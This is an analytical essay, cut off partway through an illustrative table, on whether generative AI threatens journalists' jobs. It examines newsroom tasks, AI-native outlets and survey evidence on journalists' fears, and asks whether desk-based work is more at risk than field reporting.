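# Journalists' Fear of Losing Jobs to AI, and Whether Reorganising Their Tasks Can Keep the Work Meaningful

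## Background: the tasks in a newsroom and where generative AI does them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, such as a chatbot that drafts an article from a reporter's notes. Newsrooms adopted it quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a December 2023 Associated Press survey reported by Poynter (2024), nearly 70% of the newsroom staff who responded were using it for work such as social media posts, headlines, translation, transcription and story drafts. Since ChatGPT's release, journalists have worried about how the software will affect their jobs. Many also hope it will take over the tedious parts of their work and leave them the parts they value. Both the worry and the hope concern particular tasks, so it helps to know what those tasks are and who does them.

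### One story, from tip to publication

In October 2026 an AI tool at Reach, a British publisher of national and local newspapers, found a story about a mill due for demolition on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*, gave the tool as an example of what publishers now build for themselves. Suppose a local paper with a traditional staff follows up the story.

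**Finding the story.** Without the tool, a reporter finds such a story by reading council papers, sitting through meetings, or taking a call from a neighbour. A news editor then decides whether it is worth a day's work. Few small newsrooms can spare someone to read every planning document in full, so software is attractive for this task. Local papers still rarely use it this way. In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) found that German local journalists used AI mainly for help with text and rarely for data.

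**Interviewing.** The reporter calls the mill's owner and the council, and may visit the people who live beside the mill. Generative AI helps with the preparation. In a 2026 survey by Cision, a company that sells public-relations software, 48% of journalists used AI to brainstorm angles and interview questions, according to Press Gazette. The reporter still conducts the interview and decides whether to ring back because an answer sounded wrong.

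**Transcribing.** Reporters used to type out recordings themselves. Speech-to-text software now does much of this, and it is the most established use of AI in journalism. The Reuters Institute found that 49% of UK journalists use AI for transcription or captioning at least monthly. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) report in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, that such systems work very well in English but sometimes work poorly with other languages and with dialects. A reporter who has interviewed someone with a strong accent should probably still listen to the recording.

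**Drafting.** The reporter writes the article, though at some newspapers reporters used to phone in their notes and a rewrite desk turned them into finished copy. Software can now do the rewrite desk's job. Reuters, for instance, has a drafting tool inside its publishing system that works from press releases and interview transcripts, according to Sorrentino and colleagues.

**Editing.** An editor asks what is missing from a story and whether anyone it criticises had a fair chance to reply. A sub-editor (in the United States, a copy editor) then corrects the grammar, checks names and dates, looks for legal problems and cuts the piece to length. AI handles grammar easily. It also helps with checking. The British charity Full Fact has software that picks out factual claims in a text and matches them against claims people have already checked.

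**Headline, layout and promotion.** The sub-editor writes the headline, and often a second one worded for search engines. A page designer fits the story and photograph onto the printed page, while a web producer adds them to the site with links and subject tags. A social media editor writes posts to promote the story. Generative AI is used for most of these tasks. It proposes headlines for a person to choose from, and Digiday describes publishers using it to write advertisements and social media posts and to speed up web production. The BBC automated subject tagging well before chatbots arrived, using software that sorted its articles by person, place and organisation.

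At a small paper one or two people may do all of these things.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

*Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom* (Cools and Diakopoulos, 2024) documents how journalists used the early tools, based on interviews in May and June 2023 with 15 journalists at the Dutch broadcaster NOS, the Dutch newspaper NRC and the Danish publisher Berlingske Media. All 15 called themselves early adopters, but their uses of AI were modest. A journalist made one request, got one piece of text, and carried it to the next step by hand. One asked ChatGPT for three alternatives to a paragraph that did not flow. Another had it turn bullet points into the evening email to staff. A third had it draft questions for last-minute interviews and then rewrote them.

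There were also tasks they would not hand over to AI. One praised ChatGPT's grammar but said "you can't rely on it for factual information". Another found its suggestions of newsworthy trends obvious. Most agreed that checking sources was a core task of journalism, and one expected verification to be among the last tasks still done by humans.

The main advance since then is that software can take a story through many of the steps in a row. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person prompting each one, and some outlets now consist largely of such agents. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how RuntimeWire, an American technology site, published news of rogue AI agents at OpenAI three hours before *Wired* did. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference where the disclosure was made, but its founder,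 Ryan Merket, noticed it in the live transcript of a talk and fed the transcript to his system. The agents compared it with official materials and records of earlier incidents. Merket judged the story newsworthy and well enough supported, and the first version was online about six minutes after he supplied the transcript.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, goes further. Two AI agents gather news each morning, and the system selects stories and writes them. Separate AI verifiers then check the articles and block any that fail. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not review or approve stories before they appear. Verification, a human stronghold in 2023, is therefore now done by software in at least one newsroom. It is unclear whether the software does it as well as a careful sub-editor, and Salmeri's rules, which exclude all crime and court reporting, suggest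 some caution.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* (2026) describes Daily News, an American company that opened in October 2026 and turns transcripts of public meetings and government documents into articles. Its tools also solicit advertising from local businesses and make clips for social media. By early December it had 45 publications, 11 of them without a human editor. A part-time contracts attorney in San Jose edits three of the publications and spends four to six hours a day on the work, mostly in conversation with the company's AI agents.

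AI-native outlets are not typical. Kahn notes that a database of AI projects in journalism lists only about 30 of them worldwide. Most newsrooms are still fitting AI into their existing routines. The AI-native outlets do show what the tools can do when an owner allows it. For the mill story, a 2026 system could plausibly read the planning document, find the earlier council decisions, write and check an article, and publish and promote it before lunch. But these outlets work mainly from written or recorded material, so a person still has to go and ask when the important fact is something a neighbour saw and has told nobody.

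### Jobs, tasks and exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as transcribing an interview or checking a quotation. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. The reporter on the mill story had one job, which included at least four tasks: finding, interviewing, transcribing and drafting.

Task automation means that software does a task a person used to do, whether or not any job disappears. The effect on the person depends on what other tasks they have. A reporter who no longer transcribes loses only a chore, but a freelance translator who no longer gets routine translations may lose most of their income. Sorrentino and colleagues report that newsrooms sometimes use translation software instead of freelancers for basic work.

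The amount of work a newsroom automates does not determine how many people keep their jobs. If five sub-editors each spend 40% of their hours on headlines, search wording and tags, software that does all of this frees the equivalent of two full-time posts. The publisher can cut two people, keep all five and publish more, or send two of them out to report. The saving may also be smaller, because somebody has to check the output. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, cites several earlier studies in which journalists took on new monitoring and quality-control tasks along with the software. If checking takes up a quarter of the hours saved, the software frees one and a half posts instead of two.

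Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. On the mill story, nearly all of the sub-editor's work was exposed, and a smaller share of the reporter's. The measure is useful but crude, because it treats tasks that software takes over completely the same as tasks it only speeds up, though the first kind threatens a job far more directly. A simple count of tasks also gives a ten-minute headline the same weight as a day of interviews. Exposure changes as the tools improve, so a figure from 2023 that left out verification would be too low now. Most importantly, exposure does not show whether an employer will cut the job.

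A desk-based role mainly involves working on a screen with material that others supplied. It includes sub-editing, rewriting, translating and running a website. Field reporting is gathering new information from people, places and events. The distinction depends on where the information comes from more than where the journalist works. A reporter who phones the mill's owner from the office is doing field reporting, while a sub-editor who rewrites a press release on a train is doing desk-based work. Many journalists do both in one afternoon.

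### Newsrooms were shrinking before generative AI

American newspapers lost most of their advertising income well before ChatGPT was released in 2022. According to *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (Barthel, 2023), their advertising revenue fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $9.6 billion in 2020. In 2022 it was $9.8 billion, nearly half of it from digital advertising. Income from sales and subscriptions rose only slightly, from $10.7 billion in 2005 to $11.6 billion in 2022, far too little to replace the lost advertising income.

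Jobs went the same way. The Pew Research Center used official data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to count reporters, editors, photographers and videographers in American newsrooms:

| Employer | 2008 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newsrooms | 114,000 | 85,000 | −26% |
| Newspapers | 71,000 | 31,000 | −57% |
| Digital-only outlets | 7,400 | 18,000 | +144% |
| Radio | 4,600 | 3,400 | −26% |
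| Broadcast television | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | little change |

The series leaves out the self-employed, so it misses freelancers. It also averages three years of data, which blurs the effect of the pandemic in 2020. Neither limitation changes the main point that newspapers lost some 40,000 newsroom jobs in twelve years, none of them because of generative AI. Most of the fall in total newsroom employment came early, and it was already down to 90,000 by 2014. Digital outlets grew, but added only about one job for every four that newspapers lost.

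The long-standing pressures on newspapers continue. According to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), analysts expect newspaper revenue to drop about 5% in 2026, and the price of newsprint has risen by nearly 18% in a year. The United States lost 170 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026. Several large chains made severe layoffs in late summer. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has fallen by half, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

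A publisher in that position has reasons to cut staff whether or not it buys any software. Suppose it installs a drafting tool in spring and dismisses two sub-editors in autumn. The tool may have made their posts unnecessary, made it easier to cope with a cut the publisher would have had to make anyway for financial reasons, or had nothing to do with the dismissals. Blaming AI for the losses requires some reason to think the sub-editors would have kept their posts without the tool, and the order of events alone is not enough.

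That leaves three questions. Are journalists losing jobs to AI beyond those they were already losing? Who do journalists think AI puts at risk, and does the evidence support this? Where software takes over part of the work, can a newsroom reassign the remaining tasks so that the job is still worth doing?

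## What journalists fear, and how many fear it

Suppose the sub-editor on the mill story says that AI worries her. She may expect the paper to dismiss her. She may expect to keep her post until she retires in two years but think there will be half as many sub-editors in a decade. She may worry that readers will get more errors and invented quotations. Or she may expect to stay employed but spend her days checking a program's headlines instead of writing them, the part of the job she likes.

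Journalists may fear losing their own jobs, fewer jobs in the occupation, worse journalism, or losing the part of the work they value. A person can have any of these four fears without the others, and what helps with one may do nothing for another. If her newspaper promised never to dismiss anyone because of AI, the sub-editor could stop worrying about her salary, but she would still be checking headlines. Surveys usually measure only one or two of these fears, and reports of the surveys often mix them up.

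### How the question changes the answer

In late 2023, *UK Journalists in the 2020s* asked a representative sample of 1,130 journalists how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their job in journalism within the next 12 months. The Reuters Institute's *News automation in UK newsrooms* (2025) reports that 37% of those who knew that software wrote some of their newsroom's articles were worried, compared with 27% of the rest.

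The ten-point gap is weak evidence about generative AI. Only 7% of respondents, roughly 80 people, knew of automated writing in their newsroom. The researchers drafted the question in 2019, about software that converts data into news texts, which is older and much more limited than a chatbot. The gap remained after they allowed for the outlet's type, reach and ownership, but a publisher short of money has a reason both to automate and to cut staff, and the Reuters Institute warns that the survey cannot establish cause. The 27% is more informative. The statement does not mention AI, yet more than a quarter of journalists who knew of no automated writing in their newsroom agreed with it, so any fear of AI comes on top of that.

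More journalists worry when asked about the occupation. Transitions' *New Survey of Europe's Journalists* (2025) found that 52% of 436 journalists in 33 European countries were very or somewhat concerned about AI's impact on the journalism profession. In the same survey, 65% expected to still be in journalism in five years. Since these figures add up to 117%, at least 17% were concerned about the profession but expected to stay in it. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reported that 62% of the journalists surveyed from August to November 2024 saw AI as a large threat to journalism.

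But "impact on the profession" and "threat to journalism" don't have to mean job losses. A journalist who expects AI to make articles worse without cutting any jobs could answer yes to both. Many of the British respondents were probably thinking about the quality of articles, since their most common worries, according to the University of Oxford, were the loss of public trust (60% were "extremely concerned") and accuracy (57%).

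The most widely shared concerns are about the quality of journalism. Medianet, an Australian public-relations platform, surveyed 803 journalists in January 2026 for *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026), and 93% were concerned about AI's impact on the integrity or quality of journalism. *Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (Peña-Alonso, Peña-Fernández and Meso-Ayerdi, 2025) surveyed 504 journalists in the Basque Country in May and June 2024, about a tenth of the region's media workers. Almost 90% expected AI to increase the risk of disinformation considerably or significantly.

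The Basque journalists also chose up to two risks from a list that included difficulty in spotting fakes (chosen by 382), inaccurate data (336), criminal uses such as scams, and biased data. The survey is good evidence that Basque journalists worry about fakes, but because job loss was not on the list, it cannot show that they worry about fakes more than about losing their jobs.

The European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026) covers 30 journalists' unions from 19 countries, with answers from the end of 2025. The unions were most often "very concerned" about intellectual property rights and about deepfakes and misinformation, at 60% each. Job loss ranked high but not first, even though unions exist partly to protect jobs, perhaps because copyright is something they can negotiate over. The federation also reports that 93.5% of individual journalists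 were concerned about deepfakes and misinformation, 90.3% had ethical concerns about automated reporting, and 64.5% wanted training. These percentages may rest on very few answers, since all three fit a group of just 31 people (29, 28 and 20 of them).

Surveys rarely ask journalists about losing the parts of their job they value. The closest Australian question comes from a Medianet (2024) survey in September and October 2023, in which 67% of more than 800 journalists said generative AI could replace aspects of their jobs. That could be good or bad news depending on the aspect, since few reporters would miss transcription.

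The fear comes up in interviews. In *Between interest, uncertainty, and awareness* (Arias-Robles, 2026), a BBC manager said that AI should not "leave us hoovering the carpets while it does all the great thinking". Murtuza and Oliullah (2025) interviewed 23 journalists between May and September 2025 for *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists*. One newspaper journalist said that the creative thoughts of earlier days no longer came, "because the brain is becoming lazy". This differs slightly from the loss the BBC manager described, because the Bangladeshi journalist still had the interesting work but felt less able to do it.

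### The Pressat survey

Pressat, a British press release distributor, announced on 1 May 2025 that 57.2% of journalists feared AI could replace more jobs in the coming years and that 2% had already lost their jobs to it. *57.2% of journalists fear AI could replace more jobs* (2025) is weak evidence, although it looks strong.

Pressat surveyed "2,000 working journalists across the globe". It links to a file of raw results but does not explain how it found the journalists, how many others did not respond, or exactly what it asked. These omissions matter more than the sample size, because people who are upset about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and a larger sample does not correct that bias.

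The release also contradicts itself. Its opening summary says 33.7% of respondents had seen AI used to track news on social media, but a later passage puts the figure at 57.6%. It also reports that 57.2% were concerned that AI would replace more journalism jobs, while "over 70%" were worried about AI displacing them within a few years. Read literally, these figures mean that at least one respondent in eight feared being displaced but was not concerned about AI replacing more journalism jobs, which is hard to make sense of. "Them" may have meant journalists in general, but we can't know which fear either figure measures without the wording of the questions.

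The survey still spread despite these problems. Pressat published it again at the end of May as *The Machines Are Coming for the Newsroom* (2025), and another version went out under the headline *AI Is Killing Journalism*. The NE Londoner, a local news site, had ChatGPT turn the press release into a fluent article, then told readers partway down that AI had written everything so far. The article may also have shown, unintentionally, that a drafting tool can write up a doubtful survey faster than a reporter can ring the company and ask where the respondents came from.

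Even if both headline figures are right, the 57.2% is about other people's jobs in the future and the 2% is about the respondent's own job in the past, so the gap between them doesn't show that the fear is nearly thirty times too large. If AI were going to eliminate a tenth of journalism jobs by 2030, every journalist could correctly expect more losses at a time when only 2% had lost a job to it. The 2% could also be too low or too high. Pressat surveyed working journalists, so it missed anyone who lost a job to AI and left the occupation. But dismissed journalists often have to guess at the reason, and some may blame AI for a cut related to advertising.

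Other surveys give very different counts of losses, largely because they measure different things. Jeffrey Dixon, in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), reports that about 3% of people in a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults had lost a job to AI. Like Pressat's figure, this leaves out people who are still looking for work. Medianet found that 22% of Australian journalists in 2025 had either lost work to AI themselves or knew someone who had, though its summary describes them as having "reported job losses related to AI adoption".

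Medianet's figure counts respondents who lost work to AI or know another journalist who did, so it can be much higher than the share who lost work themselves. Suppose 1% of journalists had lost any work to AI, the losses fell at random, and each respondent knew 25 other journalists well enough to hear about it. The chance that neither a respondent nor any of the 25 had lost work would be 0.99 to the power of 26, or 77%. The other 23% of respondents would truthfully answer yes, so Medianet's figure is compatible with a rate of loss as low as Pressat's. The trend is better evidence than the level, because Medianet reports the same measure each year. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, though some of the rise could come from people becoming readier to blame AI.

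### Interviews in Denmark, Germany and Britain

Holsbo, Thomsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Well-being among Danish Journalists*, went into much more detail than any of these surveys. The researchers, from the Danish Technological Institute, visited eight media companies to interview managers and journalists, who were promised anonymity. They also interviewed 11 freelancers and the head of the journalists' union's freelance group. They ran a survey from October 2024 as well, but only 85 of the union's 18,000 members completed it. Most of them had permanent jobs and were aged 45 to 64, so the results provide little information about younger journalists or those on insecure contracts.

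Some of the journalists at the eight companies were afraid that AI would replace them. Most, like their managers, thought the industry's money troubles were the greater danger. One said there had been 12 to 15 rounds of layoffs in 15 years. Another common worry was that their own jobs would be at risk because colleagues who were good with the tools would become more employable than they were. This fear was strongest where the employer restricted AI. One survey respondent worked at a company that banned it, but colleagues used it anyway, and managers came to expect the same speed from everyone.

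What managers said had a large effect on journalists' fears. When managers did not explain their long-term plans, staff guessed that jobs would be cut. Some managers were frank. One company admitted that captioning and layout work might eventually disappear, another expected to keep its journalists but employ fewer student assistants, and a third anticipated that AI would double the required output from 9 articles a week to 18. A survey respondent wrote that management had a declared goal of reducing staff and was asking journalists "to dig our own graves".

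Journalists' daily experience with the tools was calmer than this suggests. In the survey, 74% said AI had not affected their stress levels. Job satisfaction had risen for 38% and fallen for 11%. While 54% found that AI took over, to a high or moderate degree, tasks they would rather avoid, 28% said the same of tasks they enjoyed. The 28% figure is one of the few available measures of the loss of valued work, and it is not small given how little the tools of 2024 could do on their own.

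None of the freelancers had yet noticed a change in demand for their work. One had been "afraid" at first but now found the fear somewhat "overblown". Another suggested that people are ashamed to admit they fear a new technology, in which case interviews would understate the fear. The survey answers were indeed gloomier than the interviews. Holsbo and colleagues think worried people may have been more likely to fill in the survey, or the interviewees may have been unusually positive.

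Journalism students in Munich interviewed thirty German science journalists between December 2023 and January 2024. All of the journalists expected AI to change their work. Some feared job losses, especially at struggling local outlets, and one worried that AI would soon write simple science news just as well and that the job would then disappear. Others were sure that nothing could replace them. When the students asked which tasks AI *should not* take on, the journalists mixed what AI could not do with what they did not want it to do. One said that humans are better at creating content and also mentioned wanting to keep the job.

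The 21 people Arias-Robles interviewed were more confident. They worked at eight British organisations, including the BBC, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and most expected that, on balance, jobs would change rather than disappear. The article came out in 2026, but the interviews date from July 2023 to January 2024. Nine of the 21 were managers and only five were journalists, and Arias-Robles chose people with experience of introducing AI, so their views are weak evidence of whether a sub-editor on a regional paper should worry. One BBC manager did predict a complete rearrangement, traumatic for unions, after two or three years of making existing work more efficient, which would mean about now.

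### What fear is evidence of

There are good reasons to take these fears seriously as forecasts. Journalists know what their jobs consist of, including small tasks that no outside analyst would list, and they can try a tool on real work and see where it fails. The German journalist was worried about a specific task, writing simple science news, and by 2026 whole outlets were publishing articles written by software. Journalists also hear what management says. The Danish respondent who wrote about digging graves was repeating what management had said rather than inferring the danger from the technology.

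This case is much stronger for tasks than for jobs. A sub-editor can judge better than almost anyone whether software writes a decent headline, but she may know little about the publisher's debts, advertising income and plans, on which her job depends. Journalists' knowledge of the tools also goes out of date. Another of the German science journalists thought AI applications were little more than a calculator, which was defensible at the time but is plainly wrong now.

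A counterargument is that journalists' fear has other sources, which would produce it whether or not it was justified. One is the public mood about AI, which news coverage helps to create. According to *Seven In 10 Americans Expect AI To Cost Jobs, Pew Finds* (Coats, 2026), 71% of Americans expect AI to cost jobs, the third-highest share among 37 countries. In Pew's *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists*, 59% of Americans expected fewer jobs for journalists over the next two decades. Most of them have never worked in a newsroom, yet the figure is almost the same as Pressat's 57.2% for journalists. If journalists' fear came from special knowledge of their tasks, it might differ more from the public's. But the questions were not identical, Pressat's number is unreliable, and two groups can reach the same answer for different reasons. A proper test would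 compare journalists who read a lot about AI with similar colleagues who read little.

Job insecurity is a better-supported explanation. The British 27% and the Danish layoffs both show that many journalists would be anxious even without AI. *Journalists underpaid, under pressure, and leaving the profession* (2026), a survey of 124 members of the New Zealand union E tū, shows the same. Pay was the most important concern for 67%, and more than 60% did not see themselves still working as journalists in ten years. People in that position may well blame AI for a worry they already had. They could still be right to fear it, because a publisher that is running out of money is also the one most tempted to replace staff with software.

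Unfamiliarity with AI may also explain some of the fear. Basque journalists who did not use AI were the most inclined to expect it to have a large effect on disinformation. British journalists who knew or used AI more were less pessimistic, and more experienced users in Denmark generally had fewer concerns. The Basque association is fairly weak (0.12 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Using the tools may make people less worried, or worried people may avoid them. In Britain, managers use AI more, and they may also have less to lose from it.

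If unfamiliarity were the main cause, concern should have fallen as the tools spread. In Australia the opposite happened, according to Medianet:

| Year | Journalists using generative AI | Concerned about its effect on integrity or quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 79% |
| 2024 | 37% | 88% |
| 2025 (asked in January 2026) | 54% | 93% |

These figures give little support to the idea that journalists will relax once they have tried the software. Individual users could have been reassured even as the total rose, because different people may have answered each year and the tools became more powerful.

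Journalists were not especially alarmed by generative AI when it was new. Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024), in *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed nearly a million tweets by journalists at major American news outlets from before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found that the tone became more positive afterwards. However, word counts of this kind measure what people are paying attention to, which is not always how they feel, and a comparison of two periods can pick up other changes, such as the approach of Christmas. The tweets also date from before any newsroom had reorganised itself around the software.

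## Desk-based work and field reporting: who is thought to be at risk

Most of the 21 German local journalists whom Cifliku and Heuer interviewed in the summer of 2025 thought AI threatened their own role less than the roles of colleagues who did "conventional desk-bound work". Over half of the 21 acknowledged that AI might displace journalists, and one feared that it "will destroy jobs". If they are right that desk work is more at risk, publishers will cut sub-editors, translators and web producers before reporters. However, most of the interviewees were reporters, so they had a reason to hope this was true.

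### The German interviews

The interviews lasted about 47 minutes on average and were mainly about data. Cifliku and Heuer asked each journalist how they would investigate local crime using hundreds of police press releases, first without AI and then with it. Several said they would avoid such a story because they lacked the training. The journalists then watched videos of two prototypes doing the job, but did not try them. One prototype records the steps as a user clicks through a website once, then repeats them on other pages. In the other, the user types an instruction and an AI agent works out the steps. Both collected the press releases, put the details into a spreadsheet, wrote a report and mapped the crimes.

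The journalists wanted software to reword press releases, find pictures, assemble newsletters, edit short videos, lay out printed pages, and write social media posts and search result descriptions. One local reporter said of rewording press releases and looking for pictures, "that is not really journalism!" They also wanted software to watch public websites, rival outlets and their own archives for possible stories. One journalist on an online desk went further and imagined AI helping to choose the stories for the front page.

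The journalists wanted to keep human contact, in-depth local research and investigation. They expected to use the time saved to talk to people, and several thought readers would value this more as AI-written text spread. Two said of investigation that AI cannot walk into a room full of corrupt politicians. Some did not trust AI with fact-checking, while others would use it to compare sources, and many expected to spend more of their own time checking material that AI had produced.

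Cifliku and Heuer describe this as a need to recalibrate tasks to maintain autonomy. The journalists worried about losing control over automated work and not being able to verify the results. Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *On Controlled Change*, found a similar wish for control in 13 interviews at Dutch media organisations, where staff were writing guidelines, experimenting with AI tools and looking for faults in them. They interpret control as a way for journalists to protect their professional authority, meaning their recognised standing as the people who decide what is reliable news. Journalists could want control for that reason even if it did not make their work more satisfying.

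### Who was missing from the sample

The sample suited the study's main purpose of learning how local reporters without technical training handle data, but it was a poor basis for judging whether desk-bound colleagues are more at risk. Cifliku and Heuer collected hard news articles on subjects such as politics, health and education from newspapers within 100 kilometres of their institute, then emailed the journalists who wrote them. Sub-editors, page designers and translators rarely get a byline on such articles, so this method would miss nearly all of them. Only four of the 21 participants worked on online desks, and three of those also reported local news. The finding therefore largely reflects what reporters think about colleagues whom the researchers did not interview.

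Asking sub-editors the same question would help test this ranking. It would be much more credible if they agreed that reporters were safer, since they would take no comfort in saying so. But if they named reporters who rewrite press releases as most at risk, both groups might just be reassuring themselves.

The study also left out sport, show business and entertainment, which may have made the group look more confident than journalists in general. Møller, Cools and Skovsgaard (2025), in *One Size Fits Some*, surveyed 299 Danish journalists from March to June 2024 and asked how important they considered various purposes of journalism. Those who cared more about entertaining and attracting an audience were more worried that AI would take their job. Each extra point on the five-point scale for entertainment was associated with 0.29 points more worry. Journalists who put more weight on scrutinising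 politicians and businesses were slightly less worried, though that result was only borderline significant. Hard-news reporters are probably more like the second group.

Cifliku and Heuer also write that journalists' sense of agency "correlates with their perception of doing meaningful work". They did not measure this themselves but cite the Danish survey by Møller and colleagues, who did not measure agency either. Møller and colleagues asked whether AI would make the job less meaningful and compared the answers with journalists' ideas of their role. Control over one's work plausibly makes it more meaningful, but neither study tested this.

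### Why desk work might be more at risk

The German journalists did not spell out an argument for their ranking. A reasonable version would be:

- Desk-based work starts with text or pictures that are already on a screen, and it produces more text and pictures.
- Nobody has to be in a particular place to do it.
- Its errors are cheap to catch before publication.
- Publishers cut the posts whose tasks software can most easily do.
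- So publishers will cut desk-based posts before field reporters.

Desk work mostly begins and ends on a screen. Software can turn a finished article into a headline without anyone having to gather new information. But a good sub-editor also uses knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the fact that two councillors share a surname, or that residents call the bridge in the story by another name. Several of the German journalists complained that AI lacked this kind of local context. A publisher could supply some of it by giving the software access to the archive, so the sub-editor's advantage may not last.

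Desk work can be done from anywhere, but so can some reporting. A reporter can phone a councillor from any city, yet software would still struggle to take over the call if the councillor speaks frankly only because he has known her for years. When a council meeting is streamed online, much of what a reporter collects by attending in person is also available to a program that reads the transcript. Access to information that is not yet recorded anywhere protects reporters, and going somewhere in person is one way to get it.

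I find the claim about cheap errors the weakest.

A bad headline is easy to catch because anyone who reads the article can see that it does not fit, but only someone who knows both languages will notice a mistranslated quotation. At many papers the sub-editor catches the errors, so removing her makes everyone else's mistakes harder to catch, including the software's. Two of the German journalists said that most AI summaries contained factual errors that took time to fix. Still, the argument holds as long as desk errors are easier to catch than reporting errors, and they often are, since nobody in the office can tell if a reporter misunderstands what a neighbour told her.

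The claim about publishers is also doubtful. McClatchy's 2026 layoffs, for example, included field reporters. A publisher short of money may cut whoever costs most, or close an office and lose everyone in it.

The theoretical article *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* argues that AI may replace many journalists because so much of their work is routine. Routine work is common at desks, but reporters do it too. On this view, risk depends on how routine a task is rather than on whether it is desk work or field reporting, and most journalists do both safer and riskier work in a typical week.

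### The tendency to think one's own job is safer

Workers in many occupations think AI threatens other people more than themselves. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 about 10% of American workers were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation the figures were 3% and 65%. Møller and colleagues found the same pattern among Danish journalists, who worried most about job cuts across the news industry and notably less about their own jobs.

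As with Pressat's figures, both answers can be correct. The gap between them can also widen when the questions cover different periods. Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 18% of American workers thought they were likely to lose their current job to new technology within five years. When the Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 about the next 20 years, at least 63% of every age group expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

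Studies that ask people to compare themselves with others are better evidence of bias. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* (Barrera Jiménez, Arroyo Barrigüete and Garrido Merchán, 2025) found that 201 people recruited through social media expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. The tendency was weaker among those who knew more about AI. The sample was not representative, and an "impact" on a job can be a good one. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a representative Polish survey about AI's risks in general. People saw more risk for someone in their city than for themselves and those close to them, and the most for "a person in the world". Some may have taken that phrase to mean anyone at all, which would make a high answer sensible.

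Other evidence suggests that people think some jobs are safer than their own. In a 2017 Pew survey reported in Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017), 77% of Americans thought robots would replace fast food workers, 30% thought robots would take their own job, and only 20% thought robots would replace nurses. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. So people who work on screens do tend to see more risk to themselves. The same study found that British and American workers considered AI worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India thought the opposite.

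The most useful parallel is a study of tax work, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which asked respondents what share of the core tasks in four occupations software could already do in 2024. Respondents ranked the occupations much as experts did, with tax clerks the most automatable and auditors and tax advisers less so, but they underestimated the share for all four, at least by the experts' benchmark. For tax advisers, 97.7% of respondents gave a figure below that benchmark. If journalists are similar, the German reporters could be right that a sub-editor's work is easier to automate than theirs and still underestimate how much of their own work could be automated.

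### Four hard cases

A data reporter may never leave the desk, yet she produces new information from material other people supplied, such as police records or hospital statistics. The prototypes in the German study automated a large part of her job by collecting reports, sorting them and drawing a map, but they did not interpret the numbers. One journalist gave the example of a suburb with many migrants where a far-right party wins most of the votes. Software can find the pattern, but somebody has to ask people why they voted that way.

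Many of the German journalists passed data work to more technical colleagues, but could imagine doing it themselves with the prototypes. The data reporter could therefore also lose requests from colleagues, even if the software never did her job as well as she does.

How safe photographers are from AI depends on how many of their pictures document events and how many just illustrate articles. They have to be at a fire to photograph it, which protects them as long as the paper wants a picture of that event, but not when an editor needs an image for an article about mortgage rates. Some of the German newsrooms had experimented with AI illustrations, which two of the journalists considered a downgrade.

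A radio presenter works in a studio, often from a script. Reading a news bulletin aloud is easy to automate, because generative AI can turn text into speech. Interviewing a minister live is field reporting, even though the presenter never leaves the building. Listeners may also tune in because they like a particular presenter, which is unrelated to whether the work is desk-based or field reporting.

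A reporter who mostly rewrites press releases is the clearest example of why job titles are a poor guide to risk. She has the title and a byline on hard news, so Cifliku and Heuer could have recruited her. But she receives her material by email and returns it as text, as someone on a rewrite desk does, so she is probably mistaken if she feels safe compared with desk-bound colleagues.

### Two working weeks

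The invented weeks below compare the jobs by hours spent on tasks typical of a local paper. "Take over" means software could do the task and a person would only check the result. "Speed up" means a person would still do a substantial part of it.

| Job | Task | Hours | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-editor | Correcting and cutting articles | 12 | Take over |
| Sub-editor | Headlines, captions and search wording | 8 | Take over |
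| Sub-editor | Page layout and web production | 6 | Take over |
| Sub-editor | Checking names, dates and figures | 7 | Speed up |
| Sub-editor | Discussing gaps and legal risks with reporters | 4 | Little |
| Sub-editor | Planning with the editor | 3 | Little |
| City hall reporter | Interviews and calls | 10 | Little |
| City hall reporter | Attending council meetings | 5 | Little |
| City hall reporter | Reading council papers | 6 | Speed up |
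| City hall reporter | Writing articles | 10 | Speed up |
| City hall reporter | Transcribing | 3 | Take over |
| City hall reporter | Rewording press releases | 3 | Take over |
| City hall reporter | Planning with the editor | 3 | Little |

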